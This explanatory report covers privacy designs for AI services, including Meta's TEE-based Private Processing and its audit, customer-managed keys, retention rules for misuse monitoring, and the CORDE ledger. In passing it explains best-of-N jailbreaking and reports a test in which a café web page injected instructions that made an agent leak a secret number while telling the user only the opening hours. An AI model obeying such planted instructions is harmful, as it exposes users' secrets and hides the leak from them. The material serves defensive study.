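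This depends on researchers having access to the software. Meta promises to release the programs to eligible researchers, but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. It may delay releasing software that contains undisclosed security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay that strongly supports the design, describes Meta's promises on researchers' access as partly unfulfilled.

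Researchers also depend on Cloudflare to keep the log honestly. Meta describes it as a simple log without a Merkle tree, the mathematical structure that other transparency logs use to make tampering detectable. Meta replied to the auditors that an attack would require two separate companies to cooperate.

Old versions with known bugs are as dangerous here as in the bank's case. Meta sets its log entries to expire after weeks for the TEE's base software and after months for models. It also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours. Each copy of the list is valid for 24 hours, so a host that supplied an old copy could probably keep using a withdrawn version for up to a day.

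Users can ask WhatsApp to record what it sends to Private Processing, along with the attestation details. This feature is off by default.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025, with access to the source code and the machines. They reported 28 issues and later checked Meta's fixes:

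| Result | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

The final report is dated August 2025. In April 2026, Trail of Bits published a shorter account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which focuses on gaps in the attestation.

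One gap was that the TEE read a file of environment variables from the host machine after attestation had measured its software. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load extra code into a program. A Meta employee with access to the host could have used it to add code that copied users' messages into a log. The phone would not have detected this, because the measured software hadn't changed. Meta now accepts only certain variables and restricts their length and the characters they can contain.

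The host also supplied the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware the computer has, and the measurement didn't cover them. A malicious host could invent a device with access to the TEE's memory and use it to read messages or keys. Hess and colleagues showed that a false table could write to a memory address they chose. Meta replaced the startup program with one that checks the table against a fingerprint included in the measurement.

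The third gap was the lack of a nonce to show that each attestation report was new. An attacker who broke into a TEE once could copy its private key and report, then use them on an ordinary server indefinitely. The attacker could do this outside Meta by buying an AMD processor, running WhatsApp's software on it and breaking into it in private. Intercepting users' messages would still require a way to redirect their traffic, which a Meta network engineer might have. Meta now includes a nonce from the phone in every report.

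One of the two partly fixed high-severity issues also concerns AMD processors outside Meta's control. Signing keys from compromised AMD chips were freely available online, and phones would accept a report signed with one of these keys. Meta now records its chips' certificates in Cloudflare's log, so an auditor can look for chips known to be compromised. The log doesn't prove that a chip is in Meta's building or free from tampering.

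The other problem is that outsiders can't build the TEE's software from public source code and compare it with the version in the log. They have to study the compiled program, in which changing a single instruction could create a back door. Meta has published more of the code and tightened its internal checks, but the auditors didn't consider the issue resolved. The shorter account says that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy, which is too generous because these two were only partly fixed.

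The issues Meta left open are less serious. For example, encryption hides an answer's content but not its length. Meta insiders could train a model to give unusually long answers whenever a chat contained certain words, then watch the network for long answers. Meta agreed this was possible but judged that it would take a sophisticated attack and reveal very little about users, whom the attacker couldn't identify.

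A second firm reviewed the summary service (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). It listed 21 issues, bringing the total to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

The Trail of Bits audit is good evidence that outsiders examined the design closely and that Meta fixed most of the problems they found. However, the auditors didn't attempt physical attacks or examine AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. Their code review focused on chat summaries, while the 2026 white paper also covers web search and ways to set up keys for live audio and video. Trail of Bits recommended further reviews as the system developed.

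### The hardware limits that Meta admits

Meta's white paper describes a system built on NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100, which doesn't encrypt its memory or the links between GPUs. Meta says the memory is difficult to tap because of its speed and the chip's packaging, and that the GPU locks the memory during events such as a reset.

Meta says the links are also very fast and that nobody currently sells equipment for tapping them. That may change, and a well-funded attacker could build their own. Meta is considering newer hardware, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, that can encrypt the links.

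AMD doesn't promise protection against some side-channel attacks, such as those that monitor the processor's cache use. Meta says it can compensate for some of these in software.

These limits matter more than they would if Meta rented its machines, because the people the system is meant to keep out include Meta's own employees, some of whom can physically reach the servers. Hess and colleagues recommended making the machines tamper-evident and recording who had handled each processor. Meta says its data centres have standard physical security, but users can't check this.

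### How three other systems compare

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs requests that are too demanding for the model on the user's device. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel's TEEs, with the same privacy requirements. Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for Google's products. Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the Signal messaging app.

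| System | Who holds the session key? | Who can check the software? | Is anything stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | The user's device and approved servers | Outside researchers | Nothing after the response |
| Private AI Compute | The user's device and Google's attested servers | Mainly auditors chosen by Google | Nothing after the session, according to Google |
| Confer | The user's device and Confer's TEE | Anyone, because the software is open source | Chat history, encrypted with a key the user holds |

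An Apple device creates the key for its request and encrypts that key so that only certain servers can recover it. Apple says these servers run software whose measurement matches an entry in its public log, and that nobody can remove an entry without detection. This protection against undetected removal is stronger than what Meta claims for Cloudflare's log.

Apple also gives researchers a test environment and the source code for some important components, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Confer goes further, since its models and server software are all open source, according to Goodin's (2026) *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*.

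Google relies more on an outside audit. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on its review but didn't cover two parts that users' privacy depends on, the platform built on AMD's TEEs and the phone apps that use the service. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the auditors found a timing flaw in the relay that could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would make the timing hard to interpret.

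Apple promises to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even for debugging. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple can keep this promise only if it uses the system to run models, not train them, because training would retain something from the data.

### Is it still end-to-end encryption?

When Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025, it said the system would preserve WhatsApp's promise that only the people in a conversation can read it. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg later described the privacy of Incognito Chat, a Meta AI feature built on the same system, as "similar to" end-to-end encryption.

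The main objection is that the TEE is an extra endpoint, which decrypts the messages but is neither the sender nor the recipient. The other members of the family chat may not know that someone in the chat has sent their messages to Meta's servers. Meta replies that the AI features are optional, and that WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting can stop people from using them on a chat. But the setting doesn't help members who don't know about it.

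Critics also object that the secrecy depends on hardware. Trail of Bits' team said the system could withstand Meta insiders only if nobody could extract secrets from any AMD processor that phones might accept. Ordinary WhatsApp messages don't depend on AMD. InfoQ (2025) quotes a forum commenter with a related concern about Google's system, that a TEE's manufacturer holds its own keys and a government might force it to share access. Meta's threat model excludes attacks that involve cooperation with its hardware suppliers.

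Defenders of Private Processing can point out that end-to-end encryption also requires trust in software. Meta writes the WhatsApp app, which displays every message in plaintext, and a dishonest update could copy messages before encrypting them. Private Processing is also much more private than pasting a chat into an ordinary chatbot, whose provider can read it.

Meta describes Private Processing more accurately in its white paper than in its announcement. In the paper, Meta says the system aims for the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption but uses different technology with different security guarantees. It presents the system as an option for cases where end-to-end encryption is impossible and the phone isn't powerful enough to do the processing itself. Messages between phones remain end-to-end encrypted, but a message that someone submits for a summary has weaker protection.

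The design also limits what Meta can do about dangerous requests. Many chatbot companies let staff review conversations that their software flags. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues that Meta is right to rely on the model's own refusals, because sending flagged messages to reviewers would expose them again to hackers and courts. But this means that nobody at Meta would see a user's threat to harm someone.

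A court that ordered Meta to hand over past requests would get no messages from Private Processing, which doesn't keep them. A court could instead order Meta to change the software to copy future messages. Phones would accept the new version only after Cloudflare had logged it, which would give researchers a chance to find the change. But if Meta released the change together with an undisclosed security fix, researchers might have to wait 90 days to see the code.

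## Who should hold the keys to stored conversations?

Meta's Private Processing keeps no messages after a session ends. Many other AI services have to keep conversations because users want to reopen them and the developer may want to search them for signs of misuse. Someone then has to store the text and hold the key to it.

### One write, one read and one revocation

Some services let a business customer control the encryption key for its own data, which is then called a customer-managed key. Suppose the bank from the earlier example decides not to run a model itself and subscribes to a developer's chatbot, which stores its employees' conversations. The bank keeps a master key *k* in its own key management service and gives the developer's service permission to use it. With envelope encryption, a typical arrangement works like this:

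1. An employee asks the chatbot about a loan. To save the conversation, the developer's service asks the bank's key service for a data key and receives *d* and Encrypt(*k*, *d*).
2. The developer's service encrypts the conversation with *d*, stores the ciphertext beside Encrypt(*k*, *d*), and erases *d*.
3. The next morning, the employee reopens the conversation. The developer's service sends Encrypt(*k*, *d*) to the bank's key service, which checks the permission, logs the request and returns *d*.
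4. The developer's service decrypts the conversation and passes it to the model with the employee's new question.
5. A month later, the bank hears about a break-in at the developer and withdraws the permission.
6. The next time the developer's service sends Encrypt(*k*, *d*), the key service refuses. The developer still has the stored conversation but can no longer decrypt it.

The bank doesn't have to ask the developer to delete anything, or trust that it has done so. Any encrypted backups become unreadable too. The bank can restore the permission if the break-in turns out to be a false alarm. If it destroys *k* instead, nobody, including the bank, can ever read the conversations again.

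Until step 5, however, the developer's service can decrypt any conversation it has stored. Requests to the key service look the same whether they come from an employee reopening a chat, a curious engineer at the developer, or an intruder who has taken over the developer's service. An intruder who requested every data key over a weekend could read all the conversations before the bank withdrew its permission on Monday. The log might show 50,000 requests on a day when the bank was closed, but that would help only if someone were watching the log.

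Revocation may not take effect immediately if the developer's service keeps data keys in memory to avoid requesting them for every message. Revocation also locks out the bank's own employees. A separate master key for each department would let the bank cut off access to one department's records without losing access to the rest, but the bank would have more keys to manage.

### The dispute over 30 days of prompts

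Businesses with strict confidentiality duties have often avoided the problem through zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, business customers had to accept 30 days of retention on every platform that offered these models. The change didn't affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

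Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance, an attacker who tried 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 - 0.99³⁰⁰). A check that examines each request separately and keeps no record of it can't detect the pattern. Anthropic said the same of espionage and data extortion campaigns.

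By default, none of Anthropic's employees could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Many customers still objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data breaks privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That overstates the law, since the GDPR allows a company to store personal data if it has a lawful basis and follows the other rules. The customers' practical objections, which Anthropic itself later described, are more convincing. A bank that lets another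 company store its data may have to notify its clients and rewrite contracts. Other rules restrict who may read certain records, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so Anthropic's reviewers might not be allowed to see them.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example in which several requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

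A day later, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that the company was working with more than 100 customers on a system that would leave their data in infrastructure they controlled, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside Claude Fable 5.1. EFS still requires customers to retain data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can now store it in their own cloud accounts, according to The Stack.

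OpenAI published a white paper on PSP on 22 September and began introducing the system that month. Its developer documentation now lists PSP as an option for ZDR customers, who have to set up storage they control. EFS had reached beta testing by late November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a phased release from autumn 2026, and the 30-day rule remains the default for Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model on its list.

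Until EFS is ready for them, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR in their own internal applications. For the customers it has approved, it is therefore going without the long-term monitoring it had called necessary, though its real-time checks still apply and it can withdraw the arrangement. Anthropic may reasonably think that a large bank is less likely to plan a cyberattack than an unknown company with a new account, but a thief could still steal the bank's credentials. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

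### Who gets the alerts?

The main differences are in what happens to the records and to any warning that the automated checks produce:

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where records are | With Anthropic or the cloud company that offers the model | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
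| Who controls the keys | The provider, or the customer in some cases | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| Who runs the analysis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What the developer's staff can see | Flagged conversations | The category and severity of an alert | Not stated in the announcement |
| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer's staff, if it chooses this |

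Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). A customer that turns on only the storage option hasn't ruled out human review by Anthropic. If it turns on fully automated review, alerts about hacking, biological weapons or stolen credentials go to its own staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find people to handle those alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud company charges for the storage.

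Sending alerts to a customer such as a bank works well if the culprit is a thief using the bank's API credential, a dishonest employee or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. The bank wants to stop all three and can identify who sent a request more easily than Anthropic can. Alerts work badly if the bank's own management is behind the misuse. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it also receives some kind of alert. If not, it has to rely on its real-time checks and on choosing its customers carefully.

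OpenAI receives an alert under PSP and can use it to decide whether to act against the account. But its staff can't read the conversation behind the alert, so they may struggle to recognise a false alarm. Suppose the bank sends a million requests a month and the checks wrongly flag one in 100,000. OpenAI would get about ten false alerts a month. If one of them came from the bank's security team testing its own systems, OpenAI might see only a severe warning about hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI said customers could share the relevant records to support an appeal, but a dishonest customer could share only the records that made it look innocent.

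OpenAI's promise that its staff won't see flagged content has one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for manual review, even for zero data retention (ZDR) customers.

A customer that controls storage might also be able to interfere with the checks, by deleting the records of an attack before the software examines them or by revoking the key. A developer could respond by refusing new requests whenever it couldn't read the recent ones, but then an ordinary storage fault could cut off the customer's access to the model. Neither announcement describes how the companies would handle this.

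Even a short alert reveals something about the conversation behind it. If an alert can name one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, it has 32 possible values and can carry 5 bits of information. If someone had designed the checking software to smuggle out text, a thousand such alerts could carry 5,000 bits, enough for about 100 words of English. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) report in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that PSP limits the signal from each review but that the total disclosed over many reviews remains an open problem.

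### The checks still need plaintext

Automated misuse checks usually run a model on the plaintext conversation. The encrypted misuse checks described earlier are far too slow to search a month of a large bank's conversations, so some machine has to decrypt the records during the search.

OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys. This protects customers from an employee who browses stored files. But software that OpenAI writes still needs to read the decrypted records. If a programmer changed that software to copy the text somewhere else, the customer's control of the key wouldn't prevent it, because the key service would receive the same request as before.

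It therefore matters where the analysis runs and who can change the software. The descriptions of EFS are ambiguous on this. Douglas wrote that Anthropic would provide the automated systems to customers, which could mean the systems run in the customer's cloud account. Wells Fargo says in a statement on Anthropic's website that it keeps custody of the data while Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic tells customers to expect charges for moving data out of their cloud accounts, which suggests at least some records leave for analysis.

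A TEE could hold the records during the check, and attestation could show the customer which software was reading them. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes this general approach in a talk summarized in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Each update would have to wait for approval, as with the bank's own server.

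The developer's servers have to decrypt a new prompt before the model can answer, so neither zero data retention (ZDR) nor customer-managed keys hide the prompt from those servers. OpenAI is developing a separate product, Private Inference, to protect prompts at that stage with trusted execution environments (TEEs), and began a closed test of it in November 2026.

### Giving the key only to approved software

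CORDE, a research system by Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany, keeps the key from the provider's staff by giving it only to attested software. It is designed for AI agents, which often have to send some of the user's information to other services. The agent and model run in one TEE. A ledger, which stores the conversation key and a log of everything that leaves, runs in another. If the booking agent for the medical-letter app used CORDE, it would work as follows:

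1. The patient's phone checks the attestation of the agent's TEE and confirms which ledger it uses.
2. To reopen the patient's earlier conversation, the agent's TEE asks the ledger for the conversation key. The ledger sends the key only if the TEE is running approved software and is bound to the same ledger.
3. The agent decides to search the web for the clinic's opening hours. Before sending the search, it gives the ledger the exact text, the recipient and a reason.
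4. The ledger saves this record and confirms that it has done so. Only then does the search leave the TEE.
5. Later, the patient asks for all the records. The ledger signs a reply containing a nonce from the phone and the number of the latest record, say 57. The phone checks that it has received records 1 to 57, each with a valid signature.

If the provider removed record 31, the phone would detect the gap. If it sent an old reply that ended at record 30, the nonce would be wrong.

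A provider might run two ledgers, write the incriminating records to one and show the patient the other. Both would pass attestation because they run the same approved software. CORDE prevents this by giving each ledger its own signing key, which also serves as its name. Before sending any data, the patient's phone checks that the agent is using the ledger with that name, and it later accepts records only from that ledger.

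Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the log with a prompt injection attack. They gave an agent a secret reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to put the number in a web address and open it. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours, but the log contained the full address, including the number.

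The user could then ask the provider to investigate without sending it the secret. A second agent read the saved conversation inside the TEE, identified the web page as the cause, and wrote a report that left out the secret. The ledger also recorded this report before the provider received it.

CORDE didn't stop the agent from leaking the number, and the user would learn of the leak only by reading the log. The log entry gave the reason for the request as "execute the model-selected external tool", which could apply to almost anything an agent does. In the main test, agents made an average of 18.54 outside requests per task. A patient who used the booking agent every day would soon have hundreds of records, and would probably need software to find the suspicious ones.

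That test used 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Shiina and colleagues ran each task once with CORDE and once without, using a 32-billion-parameter open model on an NVIDIA H100. The average time per task was 0.44% longer with CORDE, rising from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a record in the log.

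The 0.44% overhead is low partly because the model was slow. Recording the requests took 0.8 seconds per task, so the overhead would be about 5% for a model that finished each task in 15 seconds. Both versions ran in TEEs, so the figure covers only the logging and related checks. The model completed just 13.28% of the tasks in each version. That reflects the choice of model and agent more than CORDE, since the two versions made the same requests and gave the same answers.

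CORDE's ledger could save about 877 records a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once. A larger service could give different customers separate ledgers, because each user needs to see only their own records.

The protection depends on several assumptions:

- The TEEs keep their secrets. The design doesn't cover side channels.
- Someone the user trusts has reviewed the approved software. Shiina and colleagues' own checking tool covers the agent's code, but users also have to trust vLLM, the software that runs the model.
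- The provider cares about its reputation. It could log a message in a code that only it understands, and Shiina and colleagues assume that it won't, because the message would stay in the log as evidence.
- The ledger keeps running. It consists of several machines, and if too many of them fail at once, the conversation key may be lost along with the ability to check old records.

CORDE also doesn't let the patient withdraw a key, which the bank could do with a customer-managed key. The patient has to trust the approved software to keep following the rules, but can check afterwards what it sent out.

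### Reasoning that the customer stores but can't read

Sometimes the customer stores the ciphertext and only the developer has the key. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often hide the full reasoning from customers, partly because a rival could use it for distillation. But a model may do better on a long task if it can refer to its earlier reasoning, so the developer needs a way to preserve that reasoning between requests.

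A developer that has promised ZDR can't simply store it. OpenAI's documentation explains that, for ZDR customers, its systems ignore any request to store a response. OpenAI can instead encrypt the reasoning and give it to the customer's software to look after. For the booking agent, the exchange would go like this:

1. The model reasons about which appointment to choose and asks the agent's software to check the clinic's calendar.
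2. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning with a key that it keeps, and sends the ciphertext along with the model's request.
3. The agent's software checks the calendar, then sends the result back to OpenAI with the ciphertext.
4. OpenAI decrypts the reasoning in memory, and the model continues from where it stopped.

Between steps 2 and 3, only OpenAI has the key and only the operator has the ciphertext, so a thief would have to steal from both to read the reasoning.

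The operator therefore can't check whether the reasoning repeats details from the patient's medical letter. If the patient asks what information the operator has about them, it can produce only an unreadable block of data. The operator can delete its own copy, or avoid keeping the block after the task is finished.

The developer also gives up control of the ciphertext, so it couldn't re-encrypt the blocks on its customers' computers if its key leaked. It could limit the damage by changing the key often. But once the developer destroyed an old key, the model could no longer use its earlier reasoning when a customer returned to a month-old conversation.

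Encryption alone also doesn't show that a block belongs in the conversation where it appears. Authenticated encryption adds a tag that lets the developer detect any change to the ciphertext. However, a customer could move an unaltered block from one conversation to another, where the model might treat reasoning about a harmless request as its own reasoning about a dangerous one. The developer can prevent this by including the account, the conversation and the preceding messages when calculating the tag, so that a block fails the check if it is moved.

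Strict checks of this kind can hinder honest customers. Operators often shorten old conversations to save money, and if the tag covers every earlier message, removing one invalidates the later blocks. A developer could tie the tag only to the account and conversation, not to the earlier messages, which would allow such editing but would also let a customer change the messages around a genuine block.

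The encryption also stops protecting the reasoning at step 4, when the model reads it as plaintext. A customer might then get the model to repeat it in an answer. The developer can train the model to refuse and check its answers for copied reasoning, but neither is as reliable as the encryption that protects the block while the customer stores it.

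## How would one application place its weights, credentials and keys?

A hypothetical clinic has 12 clinicians, who each see about 20 patients a day. It wants an app that records a consultation, with the patient's consent, and turns the recording into a note. The clinician corrects and signs the note, the app files it in the patient record system, and the clinic deletes the recording. The record system runs on the clinic's own server.

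The clinic is considering three designs. In the device design, the clinician's phone runs an open-weight speech recogniser and language model. In the clinic-server design, the phone sends the recording to the clinic's server, which runs open-weight models. In the hosted design, the clinic's server forwards the recording to a developer's model.

| Design | Weights | Credentials | Decryption keys | Who can read a consultation |
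|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | On each phone, but public | The phone has a short-lived login token for the record system | The phone's for recordings, the clinic's for filed notes | The clinician, and the clinic once it has the note |
| Clinic server | On the clinic's server, but public | The phone has a login token | The clinic's | The clinician and whoever runs the clinic's server |
| Hosted | On the developer's servers, and secret | The phone has a login token, and the clinic's server has the API credential | The clinic's for filed notes, the developer's for any text it keeps, unless the clinic manages that key | The clinician, whoever runs the clinic's server, and the developer |

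Researchers have built versions of the device design, including the belt-worn device described in *MDwAIstScheduler* (Mardian and Liu, 2026). A model with 1.7 billion parameters runs on the device, picks out prescriptions, test orders and other actions from a physician's speech, and files them as drafts for the physician to confirm. The audio and transcript never leave the device, although the diagnosis and prescription still go to the record system. The model got 98% of 98 test remarks right, but Mardian and Liu haven't yet tried the device with practising physicians.

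Writing a note on a whole consultation is harder. In *Preserving Privacy, Increasing Accessibility, and Reducing Cost*, Thomas, Mudgal and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to do this inside a web browser. Training reduced notes with major hallucinations (serious invented details) from 85 to 35 out of 140. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would have to catch about five seriously wrong notes. The model dates from 2025, and another model graded the notes, so the clinic should test current small models on its own consultations.

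### If someone steals a phone

A thief who can't unlock the phone probably gets nothing useful, because modern phones encrypt their storage. But he might snatch it while it is unlocked.

In the device design, the thief gets the recordings and drafts that the clinician hasn't yet signed, which might cover eight consultations by mid-afternoon. He also gets the model, but anyone can download that. The clinic can revoke the phone's token and send a command to erase the phone, but the command won't work if he keeps the phone offline. The clinic also can't recall recordings he has already copied.

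In the other two designs, the phone deletes each recording once the server has it, so the thief may find one consultation or none.

In any of the designs, the token could be a bigger problem than the recordings. If it lets the clinician look up every patient, the thief can use it to read thousands of records until it expires or the clinic revokes it. A safer token would let the app add drafts and open only the notes of that day's patients. The clinic has no API credential to replace, because the phone never had one.

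### If an intruder takes over the clinic's server

This loss is serious in every design because the patient records are on that server. Encryption at rest doesn't help much against an intruder on a running server. If the master key is in a hardware security module, the clinic can stop further decryption as soon as it discovers the intrusion, but the intruder keeps whatever has already been decrypted.

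What else he gets depends on the design:

- In the device design, he gets no recordings. But if the server also distributes the app's updates, he may be able to send every phone a version that copies them. The clinic can make this harder by keeping the key that signs updates somewhere else.
- In the clinic-server design, he can listen to each new consultation as it arrives.
- In the hosted design, he can listen to new consultations and also use the API credential at the clinic's expense. The clinic can revoke the credential in minutes. Workload identity would leave him no long-lived key to steal. He gets no access to the developer's weights.

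After removing him, the clinic has to rebuild the server and replace every credential it held. Clinicians using the device design can keep producing drafts in the meantime and file them later, but those using the other designs have to write notes by hand.

### If an intruder breaks into the developer

The developer of an open-weight model never receives the clinic's recordings or credentials, so an intruder in the developer's systems can't steal them there. But the intruder could replace the published model with a harmful version. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends checking a downloaded model's hash or digital signature, keeping a register of tested versions, and using file formats that can't run code. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the source published, so it wouldn't reveal tampering before publication. A clinic that keeps using a copy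 it tested before the break-in avoids the problem.

In the hosted design, the intruder may be able to read consultations while the model processes them, and any text the developer has kept. Thirty days of retention would cover about 21 working days, or roughly 5,000 of this clinic's consultations. With zero data retention, he would find no stored consultations but could still read new ones. If the developer stores text under a customer-managed key, the clinic can withdraw access to any text he hasn't yet decrypted.

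The clinic can also revoke its API credential and stop sending recordings. That ends the exposure but doesn't recover anything the intruder has already read. The intruder might alter the model so that it writes false notes, which is another reason for clinicians to check every note.

### When the clinic trains its own weights

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a small model. Mardian and Liu report that theirs passed 48% of the test before fine-tuning and 98% after, while an untuned model nearly five times its size passed 85.7%.

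If the clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes, though, the weights become sensitive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers may be able to extract training data from a model.

The device design would then put a sensitive file on 12 phones. A thief could try to extract it with the methods described earlier, and the clinic couldn't revoke the stolen copy. The clinic-server design is better here because the clinic can keep one encrypted copy and control the key, although an intruder on the running server could still steal the weights. If the clinic rented a server, attested key release could protect the weights from the infrastructure host. If the clinic fine-tuned a developer's hosted model instead, the new weights would stay with the developer, where a break-in could expose them.

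The clinic could avoid the problem by training on invented consultations. Thomas and colleagues used 1,500 synthetic transcripts and published the resulting model. Their transcripts covered only endocrinology, so a general clinic would need a wider set. The transcripts would also have to be invented from scratch, because synthetic data based on real records can still contain details from them.

### When the app has to work offline

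Suppose some clinicians visit patients at home in an area with no phone signal. Only the device design can write a note during the visit. The clinic-server design can keep working through an internet failure, but only inside the clinic and only if the local network still works.

The other two designs can record the visit and process it later. Recordings then build up on the phone, which makes a theft more damaging. The clinic can reduce that risk with public-key encryption:

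1. The clinic's server creates a key pair. It gives each phone the public key *p* and keeps the private key.
2. After a visit, the phone encrypts the recording with a new data key *d*. It stores Encrypt(*p*, *d*) beside the recording, then erases *d* and the plaintext.
3. When the phone reconnects, the clinician logs in and the phone uploads both pieces. The server uses its private key to recover *d* and decrypts the recording.

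Neither the clinician nor a thief who takes the phone on the way back can play the finished recordings, so the clinician has to wait for the note. The device design could protect recordings in the same way after the model has used them, but not the drafts, because the clinician still needs to read them.

Revoking access also takes longer because an offline phone can't receive an erase command or check whether the clinic has cancelled its login. The app could lock itself after 12 hours without contact, but that would also lock out a clinician on a longer trip.

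### When the best model is available only as a hosted service

If the clinic's tests show that a hosted model makes far fewer serious errors than any model it can run itself, the clinic has a medical reason to accept more exposure, because a wrong dose in a note could harm a patient more than a leak would.

The clinic may also have no affordable alternative. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) points out that large local models may need more memory and computing power than dental schools and other small organisations can afford. Sending clinical notes to an outside cloud requires institutional review, contracts and legal compliance.

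The clinic can limit what it sends to the developer. If the clinic's own server transcribes the recording, the developer receives text instead of the patient's voice. The server can also remove names and addresses, though a rare illness or an unusual job may still identify someone. Zero data retention and running the model in a TEE would reduce the exposure further.

For the clinic as first described, the device design exposes the least, if a small model writes good enough notes. If it doesn't, a larger model on the clinic's server keeps consultations in the building, but somebody has to maintain the server and install security updates. The clinic has to do some of this work anyway because its record system is on the same server. The hosted design makes most sense if the clinic can't afford the hardware for a larger model or if the hosted model is clearly better.

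### What official guidance says about weights and keys

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is the most specific official guidance on storing weights. The US National Security Agency (NSA) led the work, with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors. The guidance is mainly for organisations that run another company's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, so it fits the clinic-server design. It expressly excludes organisations that use AI deployed by others, so it doesn't cover the hosted design. It also doesn't discuss models on phones.

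The agencies recommend that an organisation:

- encrypt weights, outputs and logs at rest, and keep the keys in a hardware security module
- archive a hash and an encrypted copy of each model release, with the keys stored separately so that nobody can get both in one place
- limit access to the weights to a few privileged users, and require two people to act together
- isolate the stored weights, for example in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network
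- irretrievably delete models and keys after any process that exposes them

This advice mostly concerns weights worth stealing. Encrypting a public model gives the clinic little secrecy, though a hash would help it detect tampering. The clinic's notes and logs need encryption more than the model does. Two-person control may be impractical for a clinic with one technician, and the agencies accept that organisations will have to adapt the advice to their own risks.

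Some of the recommendations conflict with the clinic's promise to delete recordings. The agencies want organisations to log a model's inputs and outputs, and to back up logs in a form that nobody can change. A full log would preserve every consultation. The clinic could encrypt each consultation's log entries with a separate key and destroy that key on the deletion date. The backup would stay unchanged, but nobody could read those entries.

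The 2024 guidance doesn't cover TEEs, so it offers little protection for weights that a server has decrypted into memory. It calls for organisations to require authentication on any API they expose, but doesn't specify where a customer should keep its credential for somebody else's API, or whether the customer or the developer should hold the keys to stored conversations.

Later guidance fills some of these gaps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the same five countries issued in May, recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends. That advice is for AI agents, but the clinic's relay could follow it by using workload identity. The document lists the 2024 guidance as a resource, so it appears to add to that guidance rather than replace it.

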